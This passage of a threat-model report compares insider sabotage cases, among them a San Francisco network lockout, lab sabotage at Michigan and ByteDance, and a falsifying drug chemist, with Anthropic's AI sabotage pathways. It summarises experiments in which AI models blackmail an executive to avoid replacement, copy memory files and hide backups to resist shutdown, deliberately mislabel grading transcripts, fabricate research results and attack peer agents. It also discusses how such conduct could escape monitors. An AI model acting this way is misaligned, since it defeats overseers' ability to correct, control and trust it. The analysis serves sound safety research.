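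In February 2008, Tong told Childs to give access to another engineer and then to Tong himself. Childs refused both times. He warned the engineer that the system would erase its settings if managers tried to restart it. When the department announced possible layoffs that spring, Childs told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later described as a joke about his skill.

The city decided to reassign Childs after an angry confrontation with a security manager who had come to inventory the network's devices. At a meeting on 9 July 2008, Childs first claimed he no longer had administrative access. He then gave incorrect passwords and said his managers were not qualified to have the real ones. He had changed the password that morning, and a backup of the settings was in his backpack. Police arrested him three days later. On 21 July, he gave the passwords and the backup to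 Mayor Gavin Newsom through his lawyer.

The network, which more than 65 departments used, never went down, but for 12 days the city could not maintain it, diagnose faults or change its settings. Technicians postponed planned work on a building's power supply because a loss of power might have wiped the settings. The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 worth of staff time, and the recovery work continued until late November. A court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution.

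Prosecutors argued that Childs saw sole control as job security. He said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. Three experts testified at his trial that it was unwise to give out an administrative password over a speakerphone, as the city had asked him to do. But the speakerphone request does not explain the false passwords, or why he had spent months refusing to share access with an engineer who used to have it.

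Childs also argued that the law was aimed at outside hackers and that his dispute with the city was an employment matter. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that an employee commits the offence by using authorised access to deny computer services to another lawful user, even without breaking in or deleting anything.

Anthropic's eight pathways include nothing like the conduct for which Childs was convicted. He did not insert a bug or do poor work, and the network performed well throughout. He did install modems that let him connect undetected, which resembles a rogue deployment. But the city could not manage its network because he kept the passwords, and disconnecting his modems did not help. OpenAI's framework comes slightly closer with its brief entry on undermining safeguards.

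| Entry | Lu, Eaton | Akhter brothers, Opexus | Childs, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and access | Software developer with reduced access after 2018 | Contractor employees; one login still worked after dismissal | Principal network engineer with sole administrative access |
| Damage | Server crashes, deleted profiles and a lockout of thousands of users | About 96 government databases deleted | City unable to manage its network, with no outage |
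| One act or many | Several, including one prepared lockout | Many deletions, mostly within an hour | Many small steps, then one refusal |
| Alone or with others | Alone | Together | Alone |
| Aim | Apparently retaliation for a reduced role | To harm the employer and its government customers | Disputed: job security or network security |
| Discovery | Users could not log in; time to trace the code not published | Not published | Manager knew of sole access for over a year; refusal was open |
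| Time to recovery | Not published | Not published | 12 days to regain access, with further work until late November |
| Sentence | Four years | Hearing listed for 16 December 2026 | Four years and restitution |
| Nearest AI category | Targeted sabotage | Targeted sabotage, as a short rogue deployment | None |
| Coverage verdict | Partly named | Named | Absent |

### When the worker is an AI model

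Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what 16 AI models from several developers do when they learn that someone plans to replace them. Each model had access to email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that an executive would shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

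The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to use the affair for blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These rates do not predict how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goal and placed the useful secret where a model would find it. Some models may have recognised the setup as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. The experiment does show that models could identify blackmail as a way to avoid replacement without anyone suggesting it.

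Later Claude models do much better on this test, but some of the improvement may depend on recognising that it is a test. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%.

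The same follow-up includes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted shutdown by a different method. Its instructions were to comply gracefully if the operator shut it down, but it copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it deleted the visible request and secretly created another copy. The researchers were looking for failures of this kind, so the episode is not evidence of how common they are.

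Gemini's backup is partly named under the coding rule. It resembles self-exfiltration, but Gemini copied its memory files and not its weights.

Blackmail is harder to classify. Pistillo and colleagues cite Childs as an example of a harmful human insider and include blackmail among the misaligned behaviours seen in AI models. They treat it as a possible leak, because the model might disclose confidential information. But a successful blackmailer discloses nothing to outsiders, because the victim gives in. Even if Anthropic still had a leak pathway, it would cover only failed blackmail attempts.

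### Making removal costly

Anthropic's list covers self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, two ways a model could survive an attempt to remove it. It has no pathway for a model that its operators leave in place because they fear the consequences of removing it. Childs achieved this by making the city depend on him, and the models in the blackmail experiment attempted it by threatening a person.

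The term "rogue deployment" does not cover a model that persuades or frightens its overseers into keeping it, because they have authorised it to run. Childs likewise kept his job with his manager's approval for more than a year after the manager learned that nobody else could log in.

This gap is relevant to Claim 7, Anthropic's claim of sufficiency, because such resistance could plausibly make a catastrophe more likely. A developer that finds a model is misaligned needs to be able to restrict or replace it quickly to stay safe. Suppose an AI agent managed the systems a company uses to train and monitor its other models, and nobody else knew how those systems were configured. The company might then delay replacing the agent for the same reason Tong put off confronting Childs. In the meantime, the agent would still have the access it needed for any of the listed pathways.

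There are reasons to think this would be harder for an AI model than it was for Childs. The developer owns the computers and can issue new credentials. It can read the model's messages and often much of its reasoning, and it can replace one copy of the model with another that has the same skills. Blackmail adds a risk for the model, because the victim has to learn about the threat and may report it.

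San Francisco owned every device and had experts from the manufacturer, but switching the equipment off could have erased the settings it needed. Developers would face a similar problem if they could stop an agent only by losing work or interrupting a service people relied on.

Dependence is also harder to detect than a threat, because a monitor that looks for suspicious actions might not flag any single step. Childs gave a security reason for disabling password recovery, and a security officer accepted it. To notice the dependence, a reviewer would have had to ask who could still run the network if he left.

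After San Francisco regained control, it gave several engineers administrative access and returned a backup of the settings to a shared server. An AI developer could take the same precautions with any system an agent manages, and test them by regularly removing the agent and having people run the system.

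## ByteDance and the University of Michigan: sabotage of colleagues' research

Users at Eaton knew something was wrong as soon as they could not log in. Sabotage of research can go unrecognised for much longer, because experiments often fail for ordinary reasons and the people running them look first for their own mistakes. At the University of Michigan, a postdoctoral researcher spoiled the experiments of a graduate student on his team in 2009 and 2010. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, an intern interfered with his team's model training in 2024.

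### Michigan: four months of spoiled experiments

Heather Ames worked in Theo Ross's laboratory at Michigan, where she was studying a protein involved in some cancers. *Research integrity*, a feature in *Nature* (Maher, 2010), reports that four of her six samples in a routine test seemed to be out of order on 12 December 2009. The same thing happened five days later. Ames suspected that someone had swapped the labelled lids of her cell cultures, so she began writing on the bottoms of the dishes.

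Then an extra antibody twice turned up in her tests. She started running them overnight in her fiancé's laboratory. Close friends suggested she was being paranoid, and she had no proof, since she could have made any of these mistakes herself. But on 28 February 2010, she found her cells falling off the plate and smelled alcohol in the bottle of liquid she fed them.

That convinced Ames, but some of the people Ross consulted thought she was having a difficult time and wanted someone to blame. The university office that took the complaint had never dealt with anything like it. After two more incidents with alcohol, the office called the campus police on 9 March. The police investigated Ames first, interrogating her twice and giving her a lie-detector test before they considered anyone else.

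Police installed two hidden cameras early on 18 April. About 30 hours later, Ames found alcohol in her bottle again. The recording showed Vipul Bhrigu, who had joined the laboratory a year earlier, taking a spray bottle of ethanol to the refrigerator and rummaging inside for 46 seconds with his back to the camera. Ross could not be sure what Bhrigu was doing. Bhrigu confessed when an officer told him about the cameras, so the video may have been as useful for prompting a confession as for what it showed.

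Bhrigu admitted to sabotage from February onward but denied causing the earlier problems. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, reached a broader finding. According to the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2011), he tampered with materials in five experiments, switched the labels on four dishes and added ethanol to the liquid in which Ames grew her cells. The notice does not date each act, but the switched labels match what Ames saw in December. If he was also responsible for the December incidents, the sabotage lasted just over four months.

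Bhrigu and Ames were collaborating on one project and were not direct competitors. He told Maher he had become "jealous of others moving ahead" and wanted to slow them down. A judge ordered him to pay about $8,800 for materials and serve six months' probation. Ames estimated that she had lost five or six months of work, and the laboratory had to repeat everything Bhrigu had done there.

Maher had expected the Office of Research Integrity to stay out of the case, because the federal definition of misconduct covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. But the office decided that the tampering was falsification, since it had put false results into the research record. By that reasoning, a saboteur can falsify data without reporting any, because a colleague may honestly record results from spoiled samples, as Ames did.

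### ByteDance: what is established and what is disputed

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or online business and had not involved its large models.

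Posts on Chinese social media had described a much bigger attack, with more than 8,000 processors affected and losses above $10 million. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026). A *Fortune* headline nevertheless presented the $10 million loss as fact (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). When ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, it asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (Insurance Journal, 2024), or about $1.1 million, roughly a ninth of the figure in the headline.

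According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance told its staff in an internal notice in November 2024 that the intern had written and altered code to attack training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Company insiders told the site that he had repeatedly blamed other interns and had complained to the police about slander, and that this was partly why ByteDance sued.

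The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg saw the judgment and reported that he also forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

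Three accounts differ on how long the interference lasted. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said this intern had been taking other people's computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. The company's notice covers June and July. Five of Tian's former colleagues said the interference began in March, in a statement published under their own names within a day of the podcast. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), presents all three accounts.

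The colleagues' version had already appeared in December 2024, when *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a report by Tian's accusers, described five months of sabotage affecting at least two projects. The report called on a leading AI conference to reconsider an award for a paper on which Tian was first author. The allegation is more credible now that people have signed it, but some of the signatories led the affected projects, and ByteDance's notice covers no events before June.

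Tian's explanation is hard to accept if the colleagues are right about the first target. They say it was LlamaGen, an intern-led research project that used fewer than 100 processors, and that the team was not yet competing for large amounts of computing power at the time. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) adds that the methods they describe would have wasted computing power without freeing it for anyone else. Neither point disproves his claim about the ten days, since he may have described them accurately but left out earlier months.

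### From suspicion to proof

According to the colleagues, the main target from April was a video-generation project called Goku. From May to July, its team kept checking logs, rerunning jobs and trying to reproduce faults on different machines. The faults were intermittent, so when a run succeeded after a change, nobody could be sure the change had fixed anything.

They found the cause by chance. On 30 July, a team member looking into a failing job noticed that someone had altered the training software on one machine. Only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. The next day, the team found files in Tian's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training. On this account, he was exposed about four and a half months after the first faults, slightly longer than it took at Michigan.

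In both cases, the failed experiments alone could not show whether the failures were accidental or who was responsible. The smell of alcohol ruled out an accident for Ames, and the altered software did so for the Goku team. To identify the person responsible, they relied on a camera and a login record.

Researchers normally respond to a strange result by repeating the experiment. This works poorly when a saboteur can spoil the repeat too, and it can make the victim look worse. Waters and Grant (2011), in *Two counts of misconduct*, write that Ames noticed she "kept making the same mistakes". Moving her tests to another laboratory was a better idea because it changed who had access to them.

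Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, told Maher that sabotage as blatant as Bhrigu's is probably rare but that subtler kinds are likely to be more common. A researcher can hold back a colleague in ways a camera would miss, such as leaving an important step out of a shared protocol or writing a vindictive review.

### Did the saboteur join the search?

The former colleagues also say Tian kept taking part in the meetings where the team tried to find the cause of the faults. If so, he could have influenced which explanations his colleagues believed and who checked what. He would also have known how close they were to finding the altered code.

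The evidence for this is thin. It comes from the colleagues' statement, and neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 reported them. The site checked the backgrounds of three signatories and found that they fitted the projects. This supports the statement's authenticity but does not confirm each claim in it. Attendance alone would not show that he misled anyone, since a team might expect any member to help with debugging. The allegation describes a plausible method of sabotage to test a threat list against, but the verdict on the case should not depend on it.

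### AI agents that attack other agents

Anthropic researchers produced similar behavior among AI models in a 2026 experiment. They gave several Claude agents slightly different goals in a shared codebase, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and the conflict escalated to "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Anderson describes the experiment for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and says the agents often went to extremes.

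The researchers created this conflict by giving the agents goals that could not all be met. Bhrigu faced no such conflict, because he could have done his own work while Ames did hers. But the experiment shows that an agent can attack a peer without anything like jealousy, just because the peer's work gets in the way of its own assignment.

Training can also make an agent treat others as rivals. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

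Anderson also considers a form of training that developers might adopt, in which several agents share a task and each earns a reward according to its apparent contribution. He expects this to encourage agents to claim too much credit and to hide their work from one another. It could also encourage sabotage, because an agent would look better by comparison if it made its peers' work worse. Bhrigu gave much the same reason for what he did to Ames. (Anderson is also concerned about agents that cooperate without permission, so making them more competitive is not an obvious remedy.)

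### The verdicts

| Entry | Bhrigu, Michigan | Tian, ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Role and access | Postdoctoral researcher sharing a laboratory with the victim | Research intern with access to the team's machines |
| Damage | Spoiled cells, samples and test results | Disrupted model training jobs |
| One act or many | Many | Many; about five by his own account |
| Alone or with others | Alone | Alone, according to the company |
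| Aim | To slow down colleagues who were getting ahead | Disputed: anger over resources, or retaliation against another intern |
| Time to discovery | About four months from the first suspicious result | About ten days, up to two months or nearly five months, depending on the account |
| Discovery | Smell of alcohol, then hidden cameras and a confession | Altered software, then login records |
| Nearest AI category | Targeted sabotage of safety research | Research sabotage at other AI developers |
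| Coverage verdict | Named | Named |

Anthropic's list clearly covers the ByteDance case. Its pathway on other AI developers covers research and development in general, so it would include an AI model that did what Tian did at the same company, even if he stopped only five jobs.

Bhrigu's case fits the list less well. His tampering with experiments counts as targeted sabotage if cancer research is treated as equivalent to safety research. But Anthropic rates that pathway as rare and complex, whereas Bhrigu acted repeatedly and needed only a spray bottle. This report gives the list the benefit of the doubt and counts the case as a match.

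The threat list only partly covers what the agents in Anthropic's shared codebase did. It includes planting destructive code, but only in connection with safety research, and these agents were attacking ordinary software work.

### Gaps around the research pathways

The list covers sabotage of any research at other AI developers, but inside Anthropic, the two sabotage pathways cover only safety research. The pathways on training data and backdoors cover some other kinds of tampering. If an agent disrupted an ordinary training run at Anthropic, as Tian did at ByteDance, its actions might not fall under any of these pathways.

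This could matter for Claim 7. Mowshowitz argues that changing the training process in other ways can do at least as much harm as altering the results of safety research. He points to failures at OpenAI that preceded its agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face. In his view, those failures corrupted the training process as a side effect. A faulty training run can produce a model that the developer then uses, including for safety work. But many disrupted runs would only waste money, as ByteDance says happened in its case.

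Sabotage of a peer can be hard to detect because the victim may look like the culprit. A model that sandbags has to hide its own poor results, but an agent that spoils another agent's work keeps its own results good while the victim's get worse. A developer that looked only at performance might then retrain or remove the victim, much as the Michigan police began by investigating Ames. Separate credentials for each agent and a record of every change would make this mistake less likely.

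Rivalry does not change either verdict, but it could mislead a monitor. The agents in the shared codebase attacked others to finish their own tasks, so a check for agents that neglect or sabotage their assignments might find nothing wrong. Most such rivalry would be far from catastrophic, but it could become dangerous if the agent under attack was monitoring other models or testing their safety.

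Anthropic lists one thing a saboteur could do as an investigator, giving a false answer about the cause of a bug, but only as one of the many small acts in diffuse sandbagging. A false answer can do much more damage when it protects ongoing sabotage. For example, a developer might ask an AI agent why a training run keeps failing when another copy of the same model is causing the failures. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model may go wrong in the same way. Developers could apply the same rule when choosing an agent to investigate a fault.

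## A Massachusetts drug laboratory: years of falsified results

Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory Institute in Boston from November 2003 to March 2012, falsified drug tests that became evidence in thousands of criminal cases. In 2017, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases because of her misconduct (*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach*, 2017). Vipul Bhrigu's sabotage at Michigan, by comparison, damaged the work of one laboratory, which could repeat the experiments.

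### What she falsified

Police sent the Hinton laboratory about 50,000 samples of suspected drugs a year. Two chemists were supposed to test each one. The first ran preliminary tests and prepared a vial from the sample. The second analyzed its contents with an instrument that identifies a substance by its chemical make-up. The laboratory then issued a certificate that prosecutors could use in court.

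Dookhan confessed to the state police on 28 August 2012. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she admitted to "dry labbing", in which she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for them all. She had done this for two to three years before the laboratory moved her out of testing in 2011. She also admitted contaminating samples, and on at least a few occasions she turned a negative sample into a positive one. She forged an evidence officer's initials and falsified reports meant to show that the instrument was working properly.

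The second test should have caught many of her false results, but it sometimes failed. After a 15-month inquiry, the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General reported in *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) that when the instrument found something other than the drug Dookhan expected, she tampered with the vial to make the result match. A second chemist could run the instrument honestly and still confirm a false result, because Dookhan had prepared the vial.

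She pleaded guilty in November 2013 to 27 charges, including tampering with evidence, obstruction of justice and perjury. A judge sentenced her to three to five years in prison.

### The most productive chemist in the laboratory

Dookhan reported far more tests than anyone else.

| Period | Samples Dookhan reported | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | About 3,640 a year |
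| 2005 | 8,777 | About 3,640 a year |
| January to June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

The 2010 figure was the most suspicious. In June 2009, the US Supreme Court ruled that forensic chemists must testify about their results, and the laboratory's output fell sharply because its chemists had to spend time in court. Dookhan's output recovered within months, even though she spent more than 200 hours on court appearances in 2010. She also generally handled many powders, which take longer to test than marijuana, so an easier mix of samples does not explain the difference.

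Her lead over her colleagues was even larger in 2004, several years before the period of dry labbing she admitted to. The totals alone don't show whether she started earlier than she said or really worked unusually fast at first.

### What her supervisors knew

Elisabeth O'Brien, who supervised the evidence office, raised the alarm when Dookhan reported testing 617 samples in December 2009. Charles Salemi, the laboratory's supervisor, considered 150 to 350 a month acceptable. He suggested moving a senior chemist into Dookhan's room, but O'Brien and his manager, Julianne Nassif, disagreed. Nassif asked for a review of one month's paperwork instead.

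Salemi and O'Brien found missing entries, treated them as a minor problem, and did not examine the underlying test data. For one of the samples they reviewed, the first two instrument runs had been negative for cocaine and the third strongly positive.

Other chemists kept raising concerns. One of them, Michael Lawler, secretly checked how much of a testing chemical Dookhan was using and how many microscope slides she threw away. When he took his suspicions to the union, an official warned him against defaming a colleague. Two other chemists discovered that she had forged their initials.

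Salemi also did a monthly audit, checking and partly retesting five to ten random samples, at most about one in 400 of those that arrived in a month. If 1% of the laboratory's results had been false, an audit of ten samples would have missed all of them about 90% of the time. If Dookhan had contaminated a sample, a retest could have repeated the false positive.

On 16 June 2011, an evidence officer noticed that Dookhan had taken samples nobody had assigned to her, 90 in all. Before managers could question her, someone forged another employee's initials on the blank lines in the logbook. Nassif gave Dookhan a desk outside the testing area and asked her to draft the laboratory's procedures. Dookhan still tested some samples, and for several months she signed off on Salemi's audits, including audits of her own work. She testified in court 32 times between late June 2011 and February 2012.

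Nassif and her director told nobody outside the building for more than five months. The department's internal investigation then covered only the 90 samples, partly because managers assured the investigator that the rest of Dookhan's work was sound. The state police took over the laboratory in July 2012. Within days, two employees told them about the forgeries and shortcuts, and the criminal investigation began.

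### Why small falsifications were so hard to repair

Dookhan's certificates looked the same whether she had done the test or skipped it. Many of the results she reported without testing were probably right anyway, since she was guessing from samples that looked alike. But defendants relied partly on these certificates when deciding whether to plead guilty, and a conviction could affect their lives long after the sentence ended.

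By the time Dookhan confessed, nobody could tell which of her results were good. She said she might not be able to identify the cases in which she had tested properly. Courts had often ordered drug samples destroyed once a case was over, so those samples could not be retested. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called her actions a "particularly insidious form of misconduct, which belies reconstruction" in a 2014 ruling, and quoted that description again in 2017.

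The work needed to repair the damage therefore depended on how many tests she had signed, not how many she had falsified. She had worked on samples in more than 40,000 cases. If only 1% of those cases included a false result, about 400 would be affected, but the courts would still have to consider all 40,000 because they wouldn't know which ones.

The true proportion is unknown. When the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General later retested samples for which the laboratory had failed to disclose inconsistent results, it found no widespread inaccuracies. Those samples came from across the laboratory, so the retests do not show Dookhan's own error rate.

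In 2014, the court decided to presume misconduct in any case where Dookhan had signed the certificate as one of the two chemists, so defendants did not have to prove what had happened to a particular sample. Those who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial had they known about her misconduct. Someone also still had to find each defendant and reopen each case.

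In January 2017, more than 20,000 defendants had still not received adequate notice. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused to throw out every conviction at once. It told prosecutors to dismiss the cases they would not or could not retry, and ordered notice and legal help for the remaining defendants. The 21,587 dismissals followed in April. The court's later decision in *Commonwealth v. Camacho*, on a motion from March 2018, dealt with further consequences of the chemist's misconduct.

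### Is this sabotage?

Dookhan does not seem to have wanted to harm the laboratory. Salemi thought she was rushing to please people. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, she called herself "indispensable", helped with everyone else's tasks and worked overtime without asking for pay. She also claimed a master's degree she did not have. This behavior fits a wish to impress, although nobody can be certain of her motive.

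On that view, she was not a saboteur. CISA and Keeney et al. both require intent to harm, which she seems to have lacked. Her conduct is closer to fraud, if a good reputation counts as personal gain.

Her conduct counts as sabotage under the broader definition of insider sabotage, which depends on what happens to the work. The laboratory existed to produce reliable results, and she used her access to falsify them. She may not have wanted anyone to go to prison wrongly, but she knew she was reporting results for tests she had not done.

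Anthropic's February 2026 definition of AI sabotage is even broader. It covers a model that alters the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". A model that behaved like Dookhan would be a saboteur under this definition, even if undermining safety was not its goal.

### AI models that falsify labels and results

AI developers increasingly use models to grade the behaviour of other models, and those grades can determine what a future model learns. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a model would give a false grade to avoid the consequences of a true one.

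They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI models, and others involved mass surveillance. A judge model had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

In the main condition, the researchers told the judge that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. In a second condition, the "compliant" label carried the penalty instead. They made 90 calls to each model in each condition. The table gives the share of calls in which two of the judges returned the wrong label.

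| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label would discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Consequences reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Main condition with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Main condition with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts were the same throughout, so the fall from the first row to the second shows that the stated consequences affected the labels. In one case, Mythos Preview reasoned that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT" and then returned the opposite label to protect the refusal. Some errors had a more innocent explanation. When the researchers didn't mention any consequences, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls, often because it treated an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher instruction. The stricter definition was meant to rule out that reading.

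Three other Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 83% of calls in the main condition, while four models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. This difference does not show that the other developers' models judge more honestly, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as important and did not look as hard for issues that might lead the other models to mislabel transcripts.

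The clearest evidence of deliberate mislabelling comes from giving judges the option to decline. A judge that objected to the task could now decline in a form the system accepted, and the Claude models usually did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

In a separate simulation from the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro misreported its results while working as a research agent on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from a model during training. Gemini objected that the change would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent. In one run, it secretly switched the change off, fabricated the measurements the team expected and reported success. It then directed a reviewer to a different version of the model. The fictional project leader discovered the deception by comparing the files.

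Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in 1 of 20 runs. In 12 of its runs, Gemini's output mentioned that the scenario might be a test, so Gemini could behave differently in real work.

The judges and Gemini falsified their work because they objected to how someone would use it, but Dookhan had no such objection. A third simulation is a closer parallel to her motive. In it, a startup founder asks an AI agent to help him close his company. The company's records show a suspicious $35,000 payment to him, and over several requests he tries to have the evidence changed. DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

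Lynch and colleagues classify this as compliance with a harmful request, because the founder is clearly the wrongdoer. But the models still corrupted ordinary records to do what someone wanted, with no apparent goal of their own. Dookhan's supervisors thought she too was trying to please people, although nobody had asked her to falsify anything.

### The verdicts

| Entry | Dookhan, Hinton laboratory |
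|---|---|
| Role and access | State chemist with access to samples, test records and, at times, the evidence safe |
| Damage | False drug results that courts relied on |
| One act or many | Many, over several years |
| Alone or with others | Alone |
| Aim | Apparently to look productive |
| Time to discovery | About three to four years from the start of the dry labbing she admitted to until her confession |
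| Discovery | Colleagues' suspicions, missing log entries, then a police investigation |
| Nearest AI category | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research |
| Coverage verdict | Partly named |

Anthropic's description of diffuse sandbagging includes reporting fake data, which fits dry labbing well. But the damage at Hinton also depended on Dookhan altering the material for the second test, falsifying instrument checks and approving audits of her own samples, none of which are part of the pathway. Anthropic also gives the example of a model that performs badly where doing well might reduce its power, whereas Dookhan appeared to perform better than anyone else.

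The pathway on poisoned training data matches this case less closely, and using it would also lead to a verdict of "partly named". It covers false data that affects what happens later, but only where a model wants to shape its successors' goals, whereas Dookhan was not trying to steer the courts towards any outcome.

The list covers the two kinds of AI falsification better. The mislabelling experiment is named under the training data pathway, because the judges corrupted labels to try to shape future models. They were protecting a refusal to help with mass surveillance, which is hardly a sinister goal, but the coding rule settles doubtful cases in the list's favour. Gemini's fabricated measurements are named under targeted sabotage. The list deliberately omits the founder's altered records, since Anthropic's threat model excludes intentional misuse.

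Neither pathway explicitly includes a worker gradually corrupting ordinary records to get a good score. This omission matters for Claim 7, Anthropic's claim of sufficiency, because the only protection Anthropic rates as strong against each pathway is that Claude is unlikely to have the kind of goal that would lead it to sandbag or poison data. A model could fake results to score well without having such a goal.

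Anthropic's other protections would help somewhat. In February 2026, it said that people frequently took part in and reviewed all critical parts of its research, and that it filtered much of its training data automatically and checked some by hand. It estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. That estimate is about delay, but Dookhan made the work look faster, and people acted on the results.

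Anthropic also argues that training on coding and machine-learning tasks makes models less likely to sandbag, at least on work whose quality someone can check. This is plausible when the check is good. But if the check only measures whether a task appears complete, the same training could reward a model for skipping the work and inventing the result.

Such a model could make a catastrophe more likely without intending to. Suppose an AI agent was assigned to run safety tests on a new model but skipped the slow ones and reported that the model had passed. The developer might then give the new model more access, or use its results as the standard for judging later models.

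The developer would have some advantages over the Massachusetts courts. It could keep the agent's full activity logs and the exact model the agent had tested, then rerun every test that looked doubtful. But that would work only if the logs came from a system the agent couldn't edit, and rerunning the tests would not undo decisions the developer had already made.

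## The Hot Lotto fraud: a security director and his helpers

Eddie Tipton rigged American lottery draws between 2005 and 2011. He was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit that runs games such as Hot Lotto and supplies state lotteries with computers that pick the winning numbers. He put dormant code in those computers that let him predict the numbers. Unlike Annie Dookhan, who falsified drug tests alone, Tipton needed help to collect the prizes, because the rules barred lottery employees from playing. His brother and a friend helped him turn his predictions into money.

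Tipton's crime was a fraud. It also fits the broad definition of insider sabotage, because it worked by corrupting the draws.

### Three predictable days a year

Investigators said Tipton's code let him predict the winning numbers on three days of the year (Fox Business, *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*). An outside laboratory had certified the software without finding the code. Checking the generator's output would probably have missed it too, unless the testers happened to simulate one of those days.

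Dale Culler spent $45 on tickets for the December 2010 Hot Lotto draw and later sued the association. His *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017) lists eight draws that he says Tipton rigged.

| Date | Game | Prize, according to the petition |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2005 | Colorado Lotto | $568,990, won by Tipton's brother |
| 29 December 2007 | Wisconsin Megabucks | $783,257, claimed by a friend's company |
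| 27 May 2008 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Not given |
| 22 November 2008 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Not given |
| 29 December 2010 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Not given |
| 29 December 2010 | Kansas 2x2 | $44,000 from two tickets |
| 29 December 2010 | Hot Lotto, ticket sold in Iowa | About $16 million, never paid |
| 23 November 2011 | Hot Lotto, Oklahoma | $907,715, apparently paid to a confidant |

These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the states and years match those in FOX6's report on Tipton's sentencing, *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*. Investigators linked Tipton or his associates to winning tickets in seven games, worth $2.2 million in all, according to The Fayette County Record, a Texas newspaper.

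### How the odds changed

As Culler's petition describes Hot Lotto, a player picked five numbers from 1 to 47 and one more from 1 to 19. There are 1,533,939 ways to choose the five numbers, so the number of possible draws is:

1,533,939 × 19 = 29,144,841

The rules changed in 2013, so the 2010 game may have had fewer combinations, but the reasoning is the same. If every draw is equally likely, the chance of winning is the number of different tickets bought divided by the number of possible draws. Tickets cost $1 each. The table shows what happens when hidden code reduces the number of possible draws (the two smaller numbers are only examples).

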